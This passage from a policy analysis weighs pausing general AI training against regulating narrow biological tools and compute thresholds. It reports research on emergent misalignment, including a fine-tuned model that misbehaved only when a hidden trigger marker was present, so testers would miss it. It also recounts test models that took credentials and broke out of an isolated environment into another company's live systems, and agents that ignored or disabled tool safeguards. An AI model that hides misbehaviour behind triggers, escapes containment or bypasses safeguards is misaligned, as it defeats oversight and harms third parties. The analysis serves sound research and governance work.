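The best-known experiment on carry-over concerns a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to requests for coding help with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned (hostile or harmful) answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

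Betley and colleagues used several controls to find the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Neither did a model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted more of those requests than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a marker appeared in the prompt. It misbehaved on other subjects only when the marker was there, so a tester who did not know about the marker would have missed the problem.

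Later researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models, fine-tuned one each on medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times per question. The medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

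Other follow-ups make the effect look less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce the effect in twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found consistent misalignment in only two, and it was concentrated among the largest models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the misbehaviour varies between test questions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers induced the misalignment but found it brittle, and they suspect it partly reflects quirks of the datasets and tests.

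Attempts to remove the effect have had mixed results. *Conditional misalignment* tested three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. All three could make a model pass standard tests, but the misbehaviour could return when a prompt contained certain cues.

These experiments support the claim that lists of risks are incomplete, since few people checking a coding assistant would have thought to ask it about Nazis. They also weaken the case for exempting a general model once someone has fine-tuned it for one field, because the tuning can change its behaviour in others. But they do not show that dangerous abilities transfer between fields. GPT-4o could already produce hostile text, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to do so.

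### Claude Mythos Preview

A better example of ability carrying over is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes that decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of that programme, describes the model as general-purpose and attributes its cyber ability to its skill at reasoning and working as a coding agent. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not train the model to find and exploit flaws.

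Outside measurements confirm a large improvement. According to the same paper, the model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. No model could solve any of them a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find new ones. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The model found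 one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software.

Anthropic's account of the cause is plausible, though outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The company also combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into an index of overall ability. On this index, its models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where the analysts divided the trend. The estimate for Mythos Preview is uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it. Still, one would expect a broad improvement if the security skills came from general progress.

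The model did not improve equally in every field, however. Anthropic judged it more capable than its predecessors in chemistry and biology but "effectively similar" in weapons risk. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argued that the model was not even better at biology than the previous one and was "tuned to particular things". Even if Anthropic is right about the cause, finding a flaw in a program is closely related to writing one, so the case is good evidence for carry-over between neighbouring fields but weak evidence for carry-over between distant ones. In terms of the worked example, the fields are partly correlated.

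People had anticipated the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute had tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, when it began with simple questions in a chat window, and had repeatedly made its tests harder. It described Mythos Preview as a step up at a time when cyber performance "was already rapidly improving". Anthropic also had its own tests, and the model reached the top of nearly all of them. But people had not predicted well how large the improvement would be or when it would come.

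Anthropic's safety policy weighed four kinds of catastrophic risk for this model: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. It did not cover cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model, and Anthropic states that the policy did not require it to do so. Staff had measured the danger, but the policy set no limit for it. A statute with a fixed list of dangers could have the same gap. OpenAI did have a limit for cyber risk. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities.

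The Mythos case also tests the premise that few companies matter. In April, Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a finding by the AI Security Institute that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Few companies are at the front at any one time, but others soon follow. A pause that covered only the leaders would hold back new abilities for about as long as other companies needed to catch up.

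### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports a second kind of carry-over, from mathematics to the design of codes. Mythos Preview had already found programming errors in encryption software. It then found weaknesses in the mathematics of two cryptographic designs: a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, and a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. Each cost about $100,000 in computing charges, and the signature result took about 60 hours. The person supervising the signature work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

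The researchers were looking for this ability and could still easily have missed it. In the cipher experiment, the model at first declined to try, replying that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied design. A researcher wrote back that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. The model reorganised its search, and after several more messages and several days it found the improvement. A tester who had stopped after the first reply would have recorded that the model lacked the ability. It then took two researchers nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

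On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies state that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They have told the US government and are withholding their methods. Both are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

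Anthropic and OpenAI had looked for this ability too. They say they test cryptographic skill before release to learn what a model can do and to give defenders time. They don't explain how the models acquired the skill, so their statement is weaker evidence for carry-over than the July report. It does show how much the timing of a restriction matters. Both companies made their discoveries before releasing the models, so a pause on release alone would not have prevented them. A pause on training might have, but it would also have left the weaknesses for someone else to find. The companies make a similar point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

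In both security cases, the tests worked because somebody had already thought of the danger. The cases support the claim that general progress produces dangerous skills, but they are much weaker evidence of dangers in fields that nobody tested. Such a danger, though, would be missing from the record until it caused harm or someone found it by chance.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The argument for restricting general models first rests partly on the idea that new abilities appear abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues set out the standard version of this idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, successive versions of GPT-3 scored close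 to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then accuracy jumped.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a test gives credit only when every digit is right, the score is roughly the accuracy on one digit raised to the power of the number of digits. If three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, they will score about 3%, 17% and 59% on five-digit answers. The score jumps even though accuracy on each digit improves evenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic results rose smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in the BIG-bench collection occurred under two scoring rules, one based on an exact match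 and the other on the right choice from a list. They could also make abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing harsh scoring rules.

Later work has not fully supported either side. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even with smoother scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and could sometimes predict when larger models, trained with up to about four times the compute, would begin to succeed.

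The scoring criticism is right about many of the original examples, and it weakens any claim that abilities are unpredictable in principle. It does less to reassure regulators, because many harms are also all-or-nothing. For example, a burglar who must open five locks but can open only four steals nothing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine separate steps into complete attacks. Steady improvement at each step could produce a sudden rise in complete attacks, just as it does with five-digit answers. Regulators can therefore get earlier warning if they measure the steps as well as the finished attack.

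The Mythos measurements are consistent with that view. Models' security skills had been improving for years, and Mythos arrived about seven months ahead of that trend. A government that had planned for the trend would have had less time than it expected, but it would have prepared for the right danger.

### Whether better testing would be enough

One objection is that if surprises come from weak testing, governments could pay for better tests instead of imposing a pause. The record on cybersecurity supports this. Testers tracked the rise in models' cyber skills from beginner level upwards, and Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos Preview in time to withhold it. Companies could discover most dangers this way if they tested every new model in many fields. If abilities in different fields rise together, a few well-chosen tests would also reveal a good deal about abilities in the fields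 that weren't tested.

Besides coming too late to decide whether a training run should start, testing has two problems that money does not easily solve. A test can give a false negative, as the cipher experiment nearly did. A model can also become too capable for the tests, as Mythos Preview did for nearly all of Anthropic's security tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use a broad set of tests to adjust the compute cap, lowering it when new models reach the same ability with less compute. But they object to relying on tests as the main trigger for a pause, since no test covers a danger that its designers have not imagined.

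That objection has its own weakness, because no amount of testing could answer it. A supporter of a pause who relies on unimagined dangers needs to say what evidence would be enough to end the pause. One possible measure is how often independent testers find dangers that the developers missed. The 2% in the worked example would have to come down if they found few across several generations of models, and go up if they kept finding new ones in fields that the developers had ignored.

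### What a pause on general models would cost

The breadth that makes general models risky also makes them useful. The California report predicts that frontier AI will bring major advances in farming, medicine, education, transport and other fields. The skill that could make Mythos useful to an attacker also helped the organisations in Project Glasswing repair their software. One of them, the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. A ban on training Mythos would have prevented these repairs as well as any attacks the model might enable.

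Supporters of a pause can reply that existing models would remain available, along with narrow ones like AlphaFold 2. Belfield adds that a compute threshold affects only a few companies, which carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. But those companies supply models to many others, so delaying one model could delay products in every field that uses it. The size of the loss depends on how much better the next models would have been, which is as hard to predict as their dangers. The objection is therefore stronger against a long pause than a short one, and it gives governments a reason to consider restricted access, as in Project Glasswing, for a model that already exists.

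### Known dangers in narrow models

Another objection is that a specific, well-understood danger in a narrow model may deserve attention before a vague one in a general model. To adapt the worked example, suppose a general model has a 33% chance of some unnoticed danger that would cause 10 units of harm, and a narrow biological model has a 5% chance of causing 1,000. The expected harm is 3.3 units from the general model and 50 from the narrow one. These numbers are also invented, but in general the model more likely to have some danger is not necessarily the one to restrict first.

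The usual reply is that governments can deal with known dangers through specific laws. Anderljung and colleagues took this position when they left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI. It works only if governments pass those laws. Where they haven't, putting general models first means restricting an uncertain danger while leaving a known one alone. The priority on general models is best understood as a default for models about which little is known, and strong evidence about a particular narrow model should override it.

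### Autonomy as the source of risk

Some critics think breadth is the wrong property to worry about. A model that knows about many subjects but only answers questions may be less dangerous than one that acts on its own in a single field. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts, for example, that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The paper concludes that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how organisations contain and deploy models, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems.

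The incident is evidence that autonomy matters, but it does not separate autonomy from ability, because less capable models with the same freedom would probably not have found the flaw. The failure also happened during a test at one of the best-funded AI companies, which makes it harder to rely on containment alone. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows how the two properties interact. The company considered it the best-behaved model it had trained by nearly every measure, yet rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for earlier models, though still very low. Misbehaviour was rare, but more serious when it occurred because the model was more skilled.

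In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these. He considers a chess engine safe, even though it plays without help, because it can do nothing else. A rule based on this combination would restrict fewer models than one based on generality alone and would be less likely to stop a harmless chatbot.

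A test based on autonomy would be harder to apply before training than one based on generality. A developer decides much of a model's autonomy after the main training run, by giving it tools and letting it run without supervision, and customers can change it again. Generality is easier to foresee, since a developer knows from the start whether its model will take open-ended instructions. A pause on training can therefore use generality as one of its tests, while limits on autonomy fit more naturally into rules about how companies use existing models.

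## Domain-specific models that could cause serious harm

A pause limited to general-purpose models would leave anyone free to train a model that designs proteins or genomes. Such a model probably fails the legal tests of generality, costs far less to train than a leading chat model, and is often released as a free download. Much of the worry about chat models is that they could help unskilled people do what experts already can. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that some biological tools could instead advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible. A law based only on how many kinds of task a model can perform would exempt these tools.

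### What biological design models are

In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and two colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describe biological tools as narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data. Many of these tools resemble language models. A protein language model learns by predicting amino acids in a protein's sequence, and a genomic model does the same with the letters of DNA. This training teaches the models patterns, such as which changes leave a protein still working.

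Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists the main uses of these models. Some predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, some generate new proteins to a specification, and others predict which molecules will bind to each other or which stretches of DNA control a gene. A model built for one of these tasks is often useful for another. For example, researchers adapted AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, to estimate whether changing a single amino acid would disrupt a human protein.

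These models can matter at a small fraction of a chat model's compute because they have much less to learn. A protein model trains only on proteins, while most of a chat model's training covers subjects unrelated to biology. More compute also helps these models less. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse. The best tool for a given task may not be a large one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks, such as predicting how strongly a gene is expressed.

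### The lower threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold for biological models that was a thousandth of the general one. Its interim reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer used "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). A company with a model above either threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and what it found when it tested for dangerous abilities. The order did not require companies to pause or delay development.

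In early 2024, Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred biological sequence models and identified one above the threshold. The model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, is a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Training used 768 Nvidia chips for just over five months. Over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Because the only model known to exceed it came from China, a US reporting requirement would have been hard to enforce on its developers.

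Epoch AI also found that the compute used for such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years, a rate that would soon have taken many more past 10^23 had it continued. But *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, a later analysis of more than 360 models by Villalobos and Atanasov, found rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and then a marked slowdown.

The order did not define "primarily." Epoch AI interpreted it as more than half of the training data, and pointed out that a developer could then avoid the lower threshold by adding text. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model, took more than 10^23 operations to train and learned from large protein and genetic databases. Most of its training data was text, however, so it probably fell outside the biology rule.

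A much larger model could also fall outside the biology threshold. Epoch AI's example is a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, typically on about ten trillion tokens, whose data could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases. If each sequence came to 300 tokens, the proteins would make up about two trillion tokens, a fifth of the data, and account for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twenty times the biology threshold, but the model's data would not be "primarily" biological, and its total compute would be well below the general threshold. A drafter could close this gap by counting the compute spent on biological sequences, regardless of what else the model was trained on.

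In September 2024, before the order ended, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that left out the biology threshold. The operative text of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) covered only training runs above 10^26 operations. The department planned to deal with biological models in "a separate survey".

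The revocation in January 2025 ended both thresholds and the instruction that the Commerce Department keep them up to date. The order had only required reports, so the government lost its right under the order to know who was training the largest biological models, how well they guarded them, and what their tests had found. A later government that wanted to pause such training would first have to find the developers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later order did renew a related condition, which requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

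### Evo 2, ESM3 and the wider field

Epoch AI's newer database covers 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Few developers report training compute, and the available figures range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a genomic model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and is among the largest models built specifically for biology. By the same six-operations estimate, training a model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP after about 420 billion tokens. ESM3, a protein model, is another biological foundation model.

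| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the biology threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order's biology threshold | 10^23 | 1 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| Largest biology-specific training runs | About 10^24 | 10 |
| EU threshold for presuming systemic risk in a general-purpose model | 10^25 | 100 |
| Executive order's general threshold | 10^26 | 1,000 |

The developers of Evo 2 and the publicly downloadable version of ESM3 excluded certain sequences of viruses and other pathogens from the training data. They did this to make the models good at biology in general but poor at its most dangerous parts. Epoch AI cautions that if a model's parameters are public, someone can fine-tune it on the missing data and recover the ability. Filtering therefore raises the skill and effort that misuse requires, but offers less protection against people who can supply both.

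Precautions are rare in this field. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models in its database. Evo 2 is one of the few biology-specific models whose developers reported both assessing the risks and testing for dangerous abilities before release. A rule that covered only general models would therefore apply to the companies that already take precautions and leave out the developers who mostly don't. However, many of the other models probably need no safeguards, so the 1.4% figure is better evidence of how little anyone has checked for risks than of how dangerous the models are.

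The most systematic attempt to identify dangerous biological AI tools is an index by RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, ranging from protein engineering to the prediction of pathogens' properties, and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They scored each on how useful its abilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red, for high concern, and 15 as amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

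At least eight of the thirteen red tools (more than 60%) are open source. The 57 finalists came from 24 countries and the full set from 76, and most of the finalists were less than eighteen months old at the time of the study. One reason to restrict general models first is that only a handful of companies build the best ones. A regulator of biological tools would have to deal with many developers, largely universities, which produce most of the published models, and with copies that nobody can take back.

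The 13 red tools make up nearly a quarter of the 57 in the index, but the researchers picked those 57 for their advanced capabilities, so the proportion does not apply to biological tools in general. The red tools are about 1% of all those identified. A red rating is a judgement about potential misuse, and Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the highest-priority tools, which suggests that the ratings are better read as a list of what to test first.

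### How much the tools add to the risk

Experts have become more worried since 2024, but they still disagree. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published research and found no sign of an immediate risk from the chat models or biological tools of the time, though it judged many of the studies speculative or weak in method. The US National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. NTI's spring 2026 review described steady, incremental progress, but noted that the models still have difficulty predicting the effects of viral mutations and handling cases unlike their training data.

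By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape" because it shortens work that once took years of expertise and costly laboratories. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), instead argues that what a model adds depends on the user's expertise, their access to a laboratory, and how well suppliers and governments screen for misuse. According to the review, there is still no settled answer to the central question of whether a freely downloadable model gives an attacker anything beyond what published sequences and ordinary search tools already provide.

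The main reason not to overstate the danger is that someone still has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, interpret its output and make the design work in a laboratory before it can harm anyone. NTI summarises three studies of whether language models help novices with such work. A randomised trial found no statistically significant benefit in hands-on laboratory tasks. In the second study, the group with AI completed more of its laboratory objectives, but the study had too few participants to rule out chance. The third found a substantial benefit in tasks done on a computer.

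These studies tested language models rather than design tools, so they are evidence that laboratory skill is hard to acquire from instructions, but only indirect evidence of what a tool like Evo 2 adds. The randomised trial also reflects the models of mid-2025. By April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged that their newest models gave meaningful help to users with some technical background, though not the equivalent of expert help with novel catastrophic weapons.

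Automation could also weaken the laboratory barrier. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Such laboratories can still run only certain kinds of procedures, and NTI considers the gap between computation and physical work a significant constraint. NTI expects that within two to five years, systems will design, test and retrain in a continuous loop, which might remove the need for laboratory expertise.

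The need for experts and laboratories keeps novices out, but it offers less protection against state programmes and well-trained groups, which already have both and would benefit most from a better design tool. The evidence so far supports close oversight of a small number of tools, but would not justify pausing biological AI as a whole. The same models help to design vaccines, antitoxins and diagnostic tests, so a broad pause would also weaken the defence against natural and deliberate outbreaks.

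### Narrow AI in the Bletchley Declaration and after

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It names biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the declaration.

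The wording would be hard to enforce because it gives no test of which narrow systems are "relevant". It also refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" without explaining how to compare a protein model with a chat model. It is probably best read as covering any narrow model that is among the best in its own field, but that would include hundreds of harmless tools unless the condition about harm excluded them.

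Later frontier laws avoided the problem by leaving out narrow models. The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties only to general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Evo 2 would have to be broader and use about a hundred times more training compute to qualify. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, shows that dropping the generality test isn't enough to cover biological models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that both versions of the bill applied to any AI model that met their criteria, but neither had a lower threshold for biology. Even the largest biological models would have been too small to be covered.

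This omission is defensible if other laws deal with dangerous narrow models, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed. In the United States, the most obvious candidate is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill on DNA orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in February 2026, and in May NTI said it was unclear whether the bill would advance.

### Remedies for narrow models

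The simplest remedy is to restore a lower compute threshold for biological data. Developers can apply it before training, which suits a pause. But if compute poorly predicts what a biological tool can do, the threshold will catch large, harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones. Lowering it further would bring in hundreds of academic projects and still miss most fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning usually takes little compute. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are fine-tuned versions of existing models, including 58 versions of a single protein model, ESM-2.

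*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes that regulation begin with two kinds of models: those trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of compute (it suggests 10^26 operations), and those trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. The first criterion would cover no biology-specific model in Epoch AI's database, since the largest training runs used about a hundredth of that compute. The second is more promising because developers know before a training run what data they will use, and the type of data is more closely related to the danger than the amount of compute. But someone would have to keep a list of sensitive datasets, and the rule would do little about data that is already public.

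A trigger based on capability would track the danger even more closely. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, discusses one version, in which the government identifies the riskiest tools and requires their developers to assess them and add safeguards, such as giving only qualified researchers unrestricted access. It also describes a milder first step, with risk assessments based on the published literature and voluntary guidelines. RAND is turning its index into a continuously updated observatory, which could supply the list of tools. NTI finds that experts have produced many evaluations without first agreeing how much risk is acceptable, so nobody can say which result should trigger action. More testing would not solve this problem. Capability tests also require a finished model, so regulators could use them to control release but not training.

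Controlling access to biological AI tools can reduce the risks of releasing them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers based on how risky a tool is and what kind of access the user wants. A scientist could use a model under supervision through a programming interface, without receiving its parameters. Fewer than 4% of the models in Epoch AI's database are currently available only in this way. Access controls could also apply to data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 RAND recommended protecting both biological tools and datasets, including some that are contributing to current medical advances. Access controls don't work on tools that people have already downloaded. They can also make oversight harder if a company keeps its best models to itself, because outsiders then know less about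 what those models can do.

Screening DNA orders works at a later point, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. It applies whether the design came from a general model, a narrow one or no model, so it also covers tools released years ago. Screening is now voluntary, but the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would require suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. Suppliers mostly look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they may miss AI-generated designs that work but look unfamiliar. Analysts have proposed screening sequences by function instead. Upgraded screening software has caught some AI-altered sequences in recent tests, but it will have to keep improving as design tools improve.

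Of these remedies, only a compute threshold or a rule on sensitive data could let a developer know before training that a pause applies. The data rule looks better because it would leave most biological research alone and not depend on the link between compute and danger. But DNA screening should be introduced first, because it covers the widest range of tools, including those already in circulation, and doesn't require anyone to stop research.

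### When a general model operates a specialised tool

The distinction between general and narrow models matters less when a general model can operate a narrow one. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents based on language models. The agents could choose biological tools and carry out initial operations with them, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The study did not establish that the agents could produce a dangerous design, and it recommends targeted tests of that ability.

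The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two effects of combining AI agents with biological tools. An agent may lower the barrier to entry by selecting tools, fixing errors and explaining results, without advancing biology. It may also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts coordinate several tools to produce a design that no single tool could. Testing the agent and the tools separately could miss both effects.

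Some products already combine the two kinds of model. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, which NTI calls the company's first domain-specific frontier model. It specialises in biology and drug discovery, and a companion plugin connects it to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI restricts it to approved organisations. A pause that exempted any model its developer called domain-specific might exempt GPT-Rosalind. However, because it reasons about biology and coordinates dozens of tools, it is more like a general coding model than like Evo 2.

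Controlling the general model would arguably be enough for inexperienced attackers. They need it to supply the skills they lack, and its developer is one of a few companies that can monitor use and refuse requests. Safeguards inside the biological tools are weaker because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them, according to recent experiments that the Frontier Model Forum cites. If general models keep improving, agents may also become able to rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open software, so a law that covered only the tools could fail. However, researchers told NTI that companies' model safeguards often block legitimate biological work.

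Pausing the training of new general models would achieve less than controlling the use of existing ones. The agents in the RAND study already exist, and people could keep connecting them to better biological tools during the pause. Developers of downloadable models couldn't withdraw the copies already in circulation. Expert attackers would lose little, since they can operate the tools themselves. The pause would mainly prevent the next increase in what a novice could do. That would help, but DNA screening and controls on the riskiest tools and data would have to address the remaining risks.

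Combining general models with specialised tools also affects how a regulator should decide when to lift a pause. If testers examine a new general model without biological tools, they will underestimate what its users could do with it. They would need to test it with the best specialised tools available to the public, and repeat the tests when a much better tool appears, even if the general model has not changed.

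## Measuring training compute

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. A pause that used the same test would depend on how developers count compute and how well that count predicts what their models can do. Compute predicts the abilities of general-purpose language models better than those of biological models, for which it is a poor predictor because data quality matters more.

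### Estimating the total

For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token processed in training. The model multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A token counts every time the model processes it, so five trillion tokens processed three times count as 15 trillion.

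A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presuming systemic risk, but only a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. The model would therefore face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models and fall outside all three state laws.

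Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters, the active ones, are used for each token. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but activates only 50 billion per token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twenty times too high and above the threshold. Parameter counts reported in the press are therefore a poor guide to whether a model exceeds a threshold.

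Investigators can also estimate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 20,000 such chips would train the 400-billion-parameter model in nine and a half weeks. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the run would take about 24 weeks.

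The two methods can give different answers. For the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, the formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations. If its 768 chips were A100s, they would have done about 3 × 10^24 operations in five months at full speed, five times as many. A regulator can therefore use a cloud company's record of chip-hours to calculate an upper limit, but needs the developer's own logs to find out how much useful arithmetic the chips did.

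### What to include in the count

The formula covers pre-training, the long first run that produces a base model. Developers sometimes also use a lot of compute beforehand to prepare the data, and they train the model further afterward. Laws and researchers differ on how much of this additional compute to count.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance covers pre-training alone, and that re-measuring a model after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. They also considered other training compute too small to matter. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and, apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%.

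The claim about size is less accurate now because, since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes another six, so each token the model writes and learns from takes about eight. Tokens in attempts that the developer discards still take about two operations per parameter.

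Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Each token adds two operations for every active parameter of the model that generates it, which may be much larger than the one being trained. The table adds invented but possible amounts of each to the 400-billion-parameter example.

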